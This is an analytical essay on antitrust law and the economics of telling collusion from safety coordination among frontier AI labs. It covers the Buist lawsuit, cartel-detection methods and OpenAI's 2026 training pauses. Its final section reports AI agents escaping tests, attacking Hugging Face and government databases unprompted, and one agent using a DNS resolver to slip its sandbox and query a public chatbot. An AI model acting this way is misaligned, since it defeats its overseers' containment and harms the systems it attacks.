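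The Federal Trade Commission can act against an invitation to collude even if no one accepts it. Its statute bans "unfair methods of competition", and it has applied that ban to such invitations since the 1990s. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of only two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, publicly told investment analysts in detail how the company would raise its prices and which of its rival's customers it would not pursue. The commission alleged that he meant the message for the rival. Valassis settled in 2006, so no court tested the theory. Customers can't bring such a case themselves.

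Like Valassis, Amodei publicly asked rivals to hold back. But Valassis gave its rival precise terms that meant little to anybody else, while Amodei's essay proposed no speed limit and addressed a political question that interested millions of people. A case against the essay alone would be hard to win, even for a commission whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said he is suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption.

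Asking the government for help is legally much safer than asking a rival. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that railroads could campaign together for laws that would hurt truckers, even though their campaign was deceptive. In *Pennington* (1965), it extended this protection to large coal companies and a union that had urged officials to set wages high enough to hurt smaller mines. A company can therefore ask for a rule purely because it would ruin a competitor. Even if Ferguson is right about the AI companies' motives, those motives wouldn't make their lobbying illegal.

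The protection covers only the request itself. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that they could lobby together for higher pay but could not jointly withhold their services to get it. AI companies that jointly held back models to pressure Congress would face the same problem. Writing private standards doesn't count as lobbying, even if governments later adopt them. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to vote at a standards meeting, where a proposal to approve plastic pipe lost 394 to 390. The Court held that Allied Tube, one of the makers, had no immunity.

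### Public signals in Europe

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans anticompetitive "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In 1972 the European Court of Justice defined these practices as coordination in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly substitute "practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". The article's examples include agreements that limit "technical development, or investment", so a challenger would not need to argue that slowing AI progress amounts to restricting output.

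European companies may still watch their rivals and adapt. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice overturned most of a decision against producers that had announced prices to customers every quarter and changed them at similar times. Parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation, and the judges thought the structure of the market also explained the prices. But when competitors have shared their plans, courts presume that those still in the market took the information into account. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the Court held that a single meeting could be enough for this presumption to apply.

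The container-shipping case of 2016 comes closest to the public exchange between the AI companies. Since 2009, shipping lines had been announcing price increases on their websites and in the trade press, usually three to five weeks before they took effect. They gave the amount of the increase but not the full price, and they weren't bound to charge it. The announcements were of little use to customers, but they let competitors see what increase a line hoped to make and match it before anyone lost business. The European Commission worried that the lines were using them to test each other's intentions.

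The Commission made no finding that the lines had broken the law. Fourteen of them offered commitments that lasted three years from December 2016. They agreed to announce prices in a form customers could use, broken down into the main charges. They would announce these prices no more than 31 days before the prices took effect, and treat them as maximums. Having to honor the announced prices made it harder for the lines to use announcements as signals.

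The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors also warn that one company's public announcement, followed by others from its rivals, could be a way to reach a common understanding. Amodei's essay and the replies on 12 September fit that description in form. But they contained far less information than a shipping line's announcement of a price increase, and it is also useful for the public to know that a company wants outside evaluators. A European investigator would probably be more interested in the weeks of private contact than in the public statements.

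### What the customers allege in *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that they make a single claim under section 1 and ask for triple damages and an injunction. They did not sue Meta, although its chief scientist signed the July statement on pacing. According to Stan, they don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

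The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies to it as acceptances. According to Levine's account of their filing, Musk replied within about an hour, followed by Altman and Hassabis. The evidence varies considerably among defendants.

| Defendant | What its leader said in public | Private contact that Lehane described |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed limits on speed, with rivals taking part | Weeks of work with OpenAI |
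| OpenAI | Agreed with pacing, promised access for evaluators, and said two days later that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" | Weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Google | Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and linked it to the standards body he had proposed | Weeks of work with OpenAI |
| SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |

The companies' best answer is that there was nothing definite to accept. A 1984 Supreme Court decision, *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite*, requires plaintiffs to show "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Amodei committed Anthropic to evaluators but made limits on speed depend on rivals and, in part, on the government. He named no limit or starting date. Altman accepted the evaluators, which each company could provide on its own. A person can agree with an essay without promising to do what it proposes, and Musk's three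 words look especially weak as a promise.

This answer is good but incomplete. Altman's later statement that progress should be slower concerned speed itself, and companies can agree to hold back before settling the details. The conditions will help the defendants if the judge reads the whole essay, as *Twombly* allows, but the plaintiffs will benefit from the line about slowing down "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

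### Contacts, waivers and the missing slowdown

The plaintiffs say the companies' representatives had been meeting in a working group since July, and they point to the weeks of joint work that Lehane confirmed on 15 September. These contacts make the case stronger than one built only on essays. But the Ninth Circuit has held that rivals' attendance at the same trade meetings doesn't by itself suggest an illegal agreement, and the companies could have spent those weeks discussing tests, cyberattacks or how to give evaluators access. The plaintiffs had no minutes, emails or confidential witnesses to show otherwise.

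Levine says the plaintiffs also use the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement is weak evidence of a secret pact. It already had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, 267 of them anonymous, and it asked for the US government's support. Executives planning a cartel would have little reason to involve a thousand employees. But Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, so they can't dismiss it entirely as their employees' opinion.

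In the complaint, the plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They also cite Altman's remark two days later that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and Lehane's confirmation the day after that. They argue that the companies recognized they were coordinating, asked for permission and went ahead without it. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes an analysis by the AI model ChatGPT-5.6, which mentions a WIRED report that OpenAI also asked members of Congress whether an industrywide slowdown might break antitrust law.

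The waiver request is weak evidence of guilt. A company that intends to obey the law has good reason to ask where the limits are, and letting plaintiffs use the question as proof of guilt would discourage others from asking. Under *Noerr* and *Pennington*, the request also can't be the basis of liability, though *Pennington* allows a judge to admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose of other conduct. The plaintiffs seem to have planned for this. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that they object to what they believe the companies agreed on while waiting for regulation or an antitrust exemption, not to the companies asking for either.

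Altman's remark is more damaging only if the work he wanted to begin included negotiating limits on speed, which is unclear from his wording.

The customers in *Buist* can show that the AI companies talked, but their complaint doesn't identify a postponed model or a canceled training run. The telephone customers in *Twombly* had nearly the opposite problem, since they could show that companies had acted alike but not that they had talked. In *Interstate Circuit*, the Court inferred the agreement largely from what the distributors did after receiving the letter. An agreement to restrain trade violates section 1 even if nobody has carried it out yet, but without a slowdown, the *Buist* plaintiffs have to prove the agreement from vague statements alone.

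### Who has been harmed?

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers would pay the same price for a worse product, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. This theory of harm is sound in principle. If 30 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them, they lose $30 million a month, or $360 million over a year. The companies would owe more than $1 billion after the court tripled the damages. The plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one of the conspirators, and a company that paid more than its share couldn't recover the difference from the others.

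The plaintiffs will have difficulty showing that this harm has happened. They concede that no effect had reached the products when they sued, because the alleged agreement was days old and models take months to develop. They argue that the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release. That is probably not enough for damages. A subscriber who received the same model in September that she would have received anyway hasn't lost any money yet, and nobody could calculate the 5%.

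The Clayton Act lets a court issue an injunction to prevent a threatened loss, so the timing is a much smaller obstacle to stopping an agreement than to collecting damages for it. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the threat was real.

The defendants can also dispute which rule applies. If the judge uses the rule of reason, the plaintiffs will have to define a market and show that these four companies can hold back quality in it. The companies would point to competition from Meta and downloadable Chinese models. If a limit on speed counts as a limit on output, those arguments won't matter, and *Professional Engineers* would make it hard for the companies to defend the agreement by arguing that racing is dangerous.

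OpenAI may be able to avoid these questions by asking the judge to send the plaintiffs' claims to individual arbitration. It could do so if the plaintiffs accepted terms similar to the consumer terms it introduced in 2023, which required customers to arbitrate disputes individually unless they opted out.

All four companies had received the complaint by 3 October, when Levine last updated the account, and no judge had ruled on any of it. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other companies' responses a day later. The court scheduled a first case conference before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins for 23 December.

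On the evidence in the complaint, the claim for damages looks unlikely to succeed, and the claim against SpaceXAI is the weakest. The request for an injunction against the other three companies has a better chance, because they talked privately and OpenAI's chief executive publicly favored slower progress. A judge could still reasonably dismiss that request because the plaintiffs don't specify what the companies agreed to do. Plaintiffs usually get a chance to amend a dismissed complaint, and a slowdown in the meantime would supply much of what their case lacks. If the case reaches discovery, the companies' training and release plans would be much better evidence about an agreement than the public essays are.

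### A harmful slowdown can be legal and a useful one illegal

Section 1 sorts slowdowns by how companies arrange them, while an economist would care more about what they do to people.

| | Companies only watch one another | Companies agree |
|---|---|---|
| The slowdown raises profits and makes nobody safer | Lawful under section 1 | Illegal, perhaps automatically |
| The slowdown prevents a disaster | Lawful under section 1 | Possibly illegal, perhaps automatically |

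A safety slowdown works worst in the form the law allows, where developers only watch each other. They would struggle to sustain a large slowdown in training this way, but they could much more easily space out their releases. Section 1 therefore leaves companies free to try the version that most reliably helps their profits, and puts at legal risk the version with inspections and agreed limits that might protect the public.

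Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) that courts should focus less on how firms communicate and more on whether they succeed in restraining competition. This approach would catch more harmful tacit collusion, but it wouldn't necessarily make a safety pact legal, because a pact that slowed AI would also succeed in restraining competition. To uphold such a pact, a court would also have to accept that preventing harm to outsiders can justify the loss to customers, and *Professional Engineers* doesn't allow that justification.

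There is a reasonable case for keeping judges out of that decision. Nearly any cartel could cite some danger in its industry, and a judge would have to weigh forecasts of catastrophe against subscription prices. In 1978 the Supreme Court left such exceptions to Congress, which may not grant one. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, as saying "there is no world" in which he would give these companies an antitrust exemption to collaborate. Even a company with a good defense might prefer not to spend years proving it. Felstead notes that state attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government promises.

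Other plaintiffs want the companies to go slower. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed in a California state court on 12 November, names Meta and all the companies in *Buist*. It cites incidents in which AI agents attacked a university's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database without anyone telling them to. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. If they won, each company would have to slow down to obey a court order, which would not be a conspiracy.

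## What evidence would tell collusion from safety coordination?

Evidence can distinguish collusion from safety coordination only if it is more likely under one than the other. Slower training, talk of safety and a wish for inspectors fit both, so they don't help an observer tell which is happening.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debated whether a coordinated slowdown would need special protection from antitrust law. One position was that it wouldn't, because existing principles are already enough to distinguish "genuine, narrowly tailored" cooperation. This assumes someone can tell which cooperation is genuine.

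Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, rank plus factors by their strength, which is

S = (probability of the evidence if the firms colluded) / (probability of the evidence if they didn't).

Suppose 15% of cartels tell their sales staff to put price before volume, and only 0.1% of other firms do. The strength of that evidence is the ratio of the two rates, 150. Stable market shares might appear in two thirds of cartels but also in a fifth of competitive markets, for a strength of 3.3. An observer who initially thinks a cartel is 25% likely should raise that to 98% on learning of the instructions, but only to 53% on learning of the stable shares. The strength of the same evidence also varies by industry. Mills that make linerboard, the flat outer layer of cardboard boxes, run around the clock at a single speed, so their shares of production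 hardly change whether or not they collude.

These ratios compare collusion with firms acting separately. For the AI companies, an observer also has to compare collusion with safety coordination, and a fact can be strong evidence in one comparison and useless in the other. Suppose companies would exchange training schedules 60% of the time if they were colluding, 60% if they were coordinating for safety and 2% if they were acting separately. Discovering an exchange would multiply the odds of either kind of coordination, relative to separate action, by 30, but it wouldn't help the observer tell which kind it was.

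### What each explanation predicts

The table lists evidence that could help. Under separate self-interest, no company relies on the others to hold back.

| Evidence | Collusion for profit | Safety coordination | Separate self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What slows | Whatever the companies compete on, perhaps including releases, price cuts and staff pay | Work that makes models more dangerous | Whatever that company finds too expensive |
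| What starts it | Falling profits, or a sign that rivals will join | A failed safety test or an accident | A chip shortage, a share sale or a scandal |
| What ends it | Cheating, or competition from outside | Safeguards that work | The end of the company's own problem |
| Costs a company bears alone | Almost none | Some, if slowing alone would reduce the danger | Only those that bring it a benefit |
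| Freed chips and staff | Go to paying customers, or the company cuts spending | Go partly to safety research | Go wherever they earn most |
| Prices of existing models | Stay up when costs fall | Follow costs down | Follow costs down |
| Newcomers and open models | Companies try to keep them out however safe they are | Companies accept those that meet the common standard | Each company backs the rules that suit it |
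| A rival speeds up | The others punish it, perhaps with a price war | The others try to bring it back, and may give up if they fail | The others compete as usual |
| Reassuring safety research | The slowdown continues | The slowdown eases | Little changes |
| Outside checks | Members learn who cheated | The public learns how dangerous the models are | Each company allows what looks good |
| Internal documents | Forecasts of profit from joint restraint | Forecasts of accidents, and conditions for restarting | Plans that take rivals' speed as given |

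Companies with mixed motives would probably behave as the safety column predicts when caution requires little sacrifice, and as the collusion column predicts when it requires a lot.

### What slows, when and at whose expense

A promise between AI companies not to cold-call one another's researchers would suggest collusion. It would save the companies money by holding down pay, and they would struggle to explain how it made a model safer. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Google, Apple and four other technology companies of making a similar agreement about their staff.

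Slower progress in the models is harder to interpret, because customers pay for some of the same skills that worry safety researchers. A model that can fix a software flaw can often find one to exploit, so a company could call almost any improvement dangerous. But if improvements that add little danger, such as better translation, also stalled, safety would be a poor explanation. Late releases are ambiguous too, because a company may be trying to keep a capable model from criminals. A delay is more suspicious if the model has already passed the tests the company said it would have to pass.

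The timing of a slowdown can mislead as well. Harrington and Imhof's *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* describes a V-shaped pattern in which prices fall sharply before a cartel forms and then climb gradually, as citric acid prices did. A slowdown after an AI price war would fit this pattern, and one after an accident would fit the safety explanation. But the industry moves so fast that a company can usually point to a recent example of either. How a slowdown ends reveals more. If companies resume training as soon as their models meet a published threshold, they give up whatever profit the slowdown was bringing them. Colluding companies could avoid this by setting a threshold so vague or strict that no model ever meets it.

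A company that slows down alone, to its real disadvantage, gives much stronger evidence of its motives than one that refuses to. Slowing while a rival races was the worst outcome for a company in both payoff games described earlier. Suppose 20% of sincerely worried companies would do it anyway, but only 2% of companies hoping to collude. Seeing a company slow alone would then multiply the odds in favor of safety by 10. Seeing it carry on would multiply the odds in favor of collusion by only 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, because most sincere companies would carry on too. Even the customers suing the AI companies don't object to a company slowing alone. Huamani reports that they object to companies using "collective restraint" as a shortcut.

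The slowdown has to actually cost the company money, so an observer would want to know what the company had planned before the announcement and how much revenue it lost.

A company's use of idle chips is weak evidence, since even a sincere company would use them to serve customers. Staffing is more informative because a company can't easily move researchers who train frontier models into customer support. It must find them other research, let them go, or leave them doing the same work under another name. Relabeling is a serious problem because safety work and product work overlap. For example, research on getting a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

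### Prices, newcomers and open models

Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, advises against using high profit margins to screen for collusion. Margins are an especially poor guide here, because any real slowdown cuts training costs, which tends to raise margins whatever the companies' motives.

The price of an existing model is more useful evidence. Suppose four companies each charge $5 for a task that costs them $2 to run, and new chips cut that cost to $1. Competition should push the price down. If all four keep charging $5, fear of dangerous models is a weak explanation, since customers are using the same models as before. Harrington and Imhof describe a cartel in urethane, a plastic, that kept prices very stable while ingredient costs fluctuated widely. A chip shortage could also keep AI prices high, so an observer would have to check whether the companies had spare capacity.

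Kovacic and colleagues consider it very strong evidence of collusion when firms restrict supply while demand and profits are high, because a firm acting alone would want the extra sales. This evidence is less useful for AI, because companies slowing down for safety would also give up sales when demand is high. The restriction would show that they were coordinating but not why.

Critics quoted in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) worry that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. How the companies treat an equally careful newcomer would show whether that is their purpose. A safety agreement should let the newcomer join on the same terms, and it should not restrict models too weak to be dangerous, including ones that anyone can download.

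Whether companies are colluding or coordinating on safety, we should expect them to oppose a downloadable model near the frontier, because it could take their customers and nobody could recall it if it proved dangerous. The details of any rule on such models are therefore better evidence of the companies' motives than their opposition is. If only rich companies could afford the required tests, as the regulatory adviser Eric Miller feared, companies that wanted only safety would have reason to make the tests cheaper or help pay for them.

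The evidence of collusion would be stronger if several companies refused to supply a newcomer. Kovacic and colleagues describe three large firms that control an ingredient a small rival needs. No single firm can cut off the rival, because the other two would profit by selling to it, so a lasting refusal by all three suggests a cartel. The AI equivalent would be several data center owners refusing to serve a careful start-up despite having spare chips.

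### Cheats, new findings and internal documents

If one company speeds up training while its rivals hold back, the rivals may speed up too, whether they wanted profit or safety, so that response alone doesn't reveal their motive. It would look much more like collusion if they cut prices to hurt that company and restored them once it slowed down again, since a price war doesn't make anyone's training safer. Rivals that mainly feared an accident would be more likely to report the company to a regulator or publish what they knew about its models.

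New safety research offers one of the clearest tests, because it can change the case for caution without changing the profits from slowing down. If outside researchers found a reliable way to control advanced models, companies worried about losing control would want to speed up again, while a cartel would look for another reason to wait. Alarming research should make sincere companies slow further, even when that hurts them. However, the companies do much of this research themselves and could publish alarming results sooner than reassuring ones, so findings from people they don't pay make a better test.

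When companies open themselves to inspection, it matters who gets the information. Kovacic and colleagues point out that a firm normally has no reason to tell a competitor about its production, since the competitor could use this against it. A company that sent its training schedule directly to rivals would therefore look as if it was coordinating with them. If it instead gave the schedule to an evaluator, who published whether the company had kept to a safety limit, the public would benefit and rivals would learn little about its plans. A company can still game such checks by choosing which projects the evaluator sees.

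Private documents are the best evidence of motive. Colluding companies have to restrain their own staff, whom they normally reward for beating the competition. At a meeting of the amino acids cartel, the American producer ADM warned the others that salespeople would cut prices unless the producers kept them under firm control. An AI company's instruction to its staff not to pursue a rival's customers would be similar evidence of collusion. An honest safety plan wouldn't require that instruction, but it would have to include the conditions for resuming training.

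Other documents are easy to misread. A competent finance department would forecast the profits from any slowdown, even one that executives wanted purely for safety. A lack of incriminating documents doesn't show that companies are innocent, either. European cartonboard makers arranged their price increases to look as if one firm was leading and the others following, and they took care to leave no direct proof.

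### How economists look for cartels

Harrington distinguishes looking for markets where collusion would be easy from looking for signs that firms have colluded. He is pessimistic about the first approach because cartels are so rare that even a market perfectly suited to one probably doesn't contain one.

To find signs of collusion, economists can check whether firms' behavior fits any reasonable model of competition, or whether it changed abruptly. Either check can raise suspicion, but to go beyond suspicion they have to compare explanations, either by comparing the suspected firms with firms nobody suspects or by testing whether a model of collusion fits the data better than a model of competition.

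In Harrington's example, asphalt suppliers submitted identical bids to Oklahoma's state highway department for years. From 1957 they all bid 10.25 cents a gallon, while the same suppliers charged an average of 6 cents in other states. A supplier that bid 10.24 cents would have won more contracts and kept at least 7.76 cents a gallon after paying for delivery. It is hard to explain, without collusion, why none did so.

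Collusion can also make prices unusually steady, because a cartel can't change its price without consulting its members. Harrington and Imhof report that the price of frozen perch typically varied by 2.2% around its average while a cartel was operating and by 9.5% afterward. Costs were only modestly steadier in the cartel years. When a cartel selling generic drugs to Mexico's largest public health provider collapsed, the prices of insulin and calcium fell sharply and became more variable.

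Economists call such an abrupt change a structural break. To test for one at a particular date, they need a reason for choosing that date that is independent of the data. Otherwise, they can pick the point where the line bends and declare the bend significant. If an analyst tried 20 unrelated dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The risk is lower in a real series, because neighboring dates are related, but it is still well above 5%. For the AI companies, 12 September 2026 is a reasonable date to test because Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies appeared that day, so anyone could have chosen it without looking at a chart of AI progress. A slowdown after that date could still come from a technical obstacle or a lack of chips.

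Harrington admits that the theory behind these methods mostly fails to separate tacit from explicit collusion, and it wasn't meant to separate either one from safety coordination. A cartel can also beat some of the tests. If a test looks for suspicious patterns among bids, for instance, the members can calculate their competitive bids and raise them all by the same percentage. But they can't hide everything, because a cartel has to raise prices to be worthwhile. AI companies could similarly disguise a slowdown by launching models on schedule with smaller improvements, but customers would eventually notice.

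### What airlines said and how many seats they flew

Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, studied public statements that might have helped rival airlines limit capacity together. Every quarter, airline executives answer investors' questions on a conference call that competitors can also hear. Several had praised "capacity discipline", which roughly means not adding too many seats. The passengers' lawsuit described earlier was based on these remarks.

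Aryal and colleagues used software to search transcripts of the calls for references to capacity discipline. They matched the results with the number of seats airlines offered each month on each route between 2003 and 2016, focusing on the legacy airlines, the older national carriers such as American and Delta. When all the legacy airlines on a route had been talking about capacity discipline, they offered 2.02% fewer seats there than they otherwise would have.

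An innocent explanation is that each airline was telling investors about cuts it had already decided to make. In that case, an airline that talked about discipline should also have cut seats on routes where its competitors stayed silent or where it had no competitors. Aryal and colleagues checked both kinds of route, as well as routes where all but one of the legacy airlines had talked. They found the reduction only where all the legacy airlines had talked at the same time. A general shock, such as expensive fuel, is also a less likely explanation, because it would have affected the other routes too.

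An important weakness of the study is that its result did not hold up when Aryal and colleagues defined routes as pairs of cities instead of pairs of airports. The definition matters because a passenger flying to New York, for example, can choose among three large airports. They are also cautious about treating their estimates as proof of an illegal agreement. The estimates show a connection between what airlines said together and what they did, but not what the executives intended.

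### Could the same study work for AI companies?

An AI version of the airline study would replace routes with types of product, such as coding assistants or translation tools, and seats with the speed of improvement. An economist would check whether a type of product improved more slowly after all the developers competing in it had called for pacing, and whether there was no such slowdown when one of them had stayed silent. That could help show coordination, but to learn about motives, the economist would also have to compare dangerous products with harmless ones.

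| | Developers compete closely | One developer has the product to itself |
|---|---|---|
| More dangerous as it improves | Collusion and safety both predict slowing | Only safety predicts slowing |
| Little danger | Only collusion predicts slowing | Neither predicts slowing |

The top-left and bottom-right boxes would not help tell the motives apart, but the other two would help a lot. Unfortunately, the top-left box probably describes most of what frontier developers sell. One training run also tends to improve many products, so a company might be unable to slow its dangerous products without slowing the rest.

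The lack of data is a bigger problem. Airlines have to report how many seats they offer to the government, but AI companies don't have to publish how much computing power they use for each product or when they start training a model. Mostly the same few developers also compete across products, so there are hardly any cases where only some of the competitors called for pacing.

For the next few years, there will also be too few AI releases for a statistical study to detect anything but a large slowdown. Suppose each of four developers normally launches an important model every four months, give or take a month and a half. If they slow down by a quarter, the average gap grows to 5.3 months. An economist would then have about 12 releases from the year before the slowdown and 9 from the year after, barely enough to tell the change from chance. Detecting an effect as small as the airlines' 2%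 would require more than 2,500 releases both before and after the change.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose an observer knows that the companies coordinated and thinks collusion and safety are equally likely to be the reason. Three new facts then come out. The probabilities are invented.

| Fact | Probability if they are colluding | Probability if they are coordinating for safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
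| They postpone models that have passed safety tests | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Their profit margins rise | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| They cut prices less often | 60% | 30% | 2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, so the odds of collusion are now 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. That is slightly above the 90% that Kovacic and colleagues suggest as a rough standard for a criminal conviction.

But multiplying the ratios counts some of the evidence more than once, because postponing new models would by itself tend to raise margins and make price cuts rarer. Suppose that after companies postpone their models, the other two facts follow 80% of the time whatever the motive. Their combined ratio is then 0.8/0.8, or 1, so all three facts together support collusion no more strongly than the first one alone, and the probability of collusion is 75%. If the connection is looser and the second and third facts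 have ratios of 1.3 and 1.2, the probability is 82%.

Evidence can also be stronger in combination. Late releases alone might mean the models are dangerous, and competing companies normally train at full speed, but the two together fit a profit motive better than a fear of losing control. Leslie argues in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) that federal courts increasingly miss such connections because they consider each piece of evidence separately and disregard it if it can't prove a conspiracy on its own.

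The conclusion depends as much on the observer's initial estimate as on the likelihood ratios. An observer who initially thought collusion only 20% likely would raise that to 43% after the same three facts, if the last two added no evidence beyond the first.

Leaving out an explanation can also distort the result. Suppose the observer isn't sure the companies coordinated at all and starts with equal weight on collusion, safety coordination and separate self-interest. Companies short of chips might each postpone models for their own reasons, so the three facts could be as likely under self-interest as under collusion. The probability of collusion would then be 3/(3 + 1 + 3), which is also 43%. A record of the companies discussing release dates with one another would be more useful here than further evidence of high margins, because companies acting separately would have little reason for such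 discussions.

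## What have the companies done since they said they would slow?

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice between late July and late October 2026, each time after its AI agents escaped from a test. These pauses are the clearest case that year of a frontier developer slowing down, but they were short and OpenAI acted alone. By mid-November, both OpenAI and Anthropic were selling their most capable models yet.

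### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause came before Amodei's September essay. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face, and shut the swarm down. The company then paused training for two weeks from late July while it improved security and monitoring, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). In early August it also paused some testing of Astra, an unreleased model that had made large advances in coding and cybersecurity, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

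OpenAI disclosed the training pause on 18 August. ABC News took this to mean that the company was about to pause, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described the pause as under way. Kahn's earlier dates fit better with OpenAI's own past-tense statement that it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". If the pause was already over, no rival could have matched it, whereas a company hoping to start a joint slowdown would want its competitors to know in advance. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but added that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

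Axios reported that OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after pausing the tests. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that customers used the model so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. It also reported that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. So the day before Amodei's essay, OpenAI was short of chips and its chief executive was already interested in a coordinated slowdown. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said the shift toward safety would have a cost but be worth it.

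The second known escape happened on 20 September. OpenAI was testing how well an agent could search for information and had cut it off from the internet, but the agent could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. The agent used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the escape five days later and again stopped training its most advanced models. It said it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for others. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

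The pauses lasted about six weeks in total over three months. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". The pause probably did set OpenAI back, because it lost research time while Anthropic was preparing a model that would overtake Astra. But OpenAI was also turning customers away for lack of chips that month, so it may have profited from using any chips the pause freed to serve them.

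The pauses can hardly have been collusion, since each began because of an accident and ended with a security fix, and reporters described no matching pause by a rival. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI was putting safety ahead of profit. By late September it had acknowledged dozens of incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, and a company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have paused too. The pauses also don't show whether OpenAI hoped for a joint slowdown, since it would have had just as much reason to keep its agents from hacking governments either way.

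### What the November models can show

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 17 November. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Epoch gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

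Progress on the index had already sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the preceding two years as over the two years before that. In September 2026 Epoch put the recent trend at about 14 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 when it was released in November 2025, so a year of growth at that rate would bring the best score to 168. Fable 5.2 scored six points above that, assuming the scale hasn't shifted since.

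This is good evidence that AI capabilities were still improving quickly, but it can't show whether anyone slowed down after 12 September. Developers spend months training a model and then more time testing it before release. If this takes six months, work on a model released in November began in May, and the first model started after Amodei's essay would appear in March 2027. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed in early September that it had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. It then stopped training its most advanced models for about four of the nine weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, so much of the work on that model was probably done before the pacing debate began. But the later stages of training can be quick, so the November models may include some work done after the essay.

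The index is also too imprecise to reveal a modest slowdown so soon. At 14 points a year, the best score should rise by 3.5 points in three months. Even if every developer had slowed by a quarter on 12 September and the effect had reached customers immediately, the score would have been less than one point lower by mid-December. Six weeks without any progress would lower it by about 1.6 points. Both differences are much smaller than Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro, which spans nearly seven points.

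The gap between releases shows no obvious delay either. OpenAI launched two versions of Astra within about eleven weeks. Spacing out releases would be the easiest kind of slowdown to sustain, but if the companies had agreed to do so, they were not keeping to the agreement in November.

METR, an outside group, assessed Anthropic from the inside. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was accelerating, and was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. The figure has a wide margin of error, and Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. Still, a company pretending to slow down would not want that verdict published.

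### More chips, and less certainty about how companies use them

Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. That growth is slower than in 2023, but pacing can't be the reason, because the data end in mid-2026, before any of the chief executives had publicly endorsed it.

Growth this fast makes a slowdown harder to define. A company whose stock of chips doubles every nine months has 26% more chips after three months. It could then cut the share used for training by a fifth and still train with as much computing power as before. The company could truthfully say that it was devoting less of its capacity to training, but a customer or a safety researcher would see little difference.

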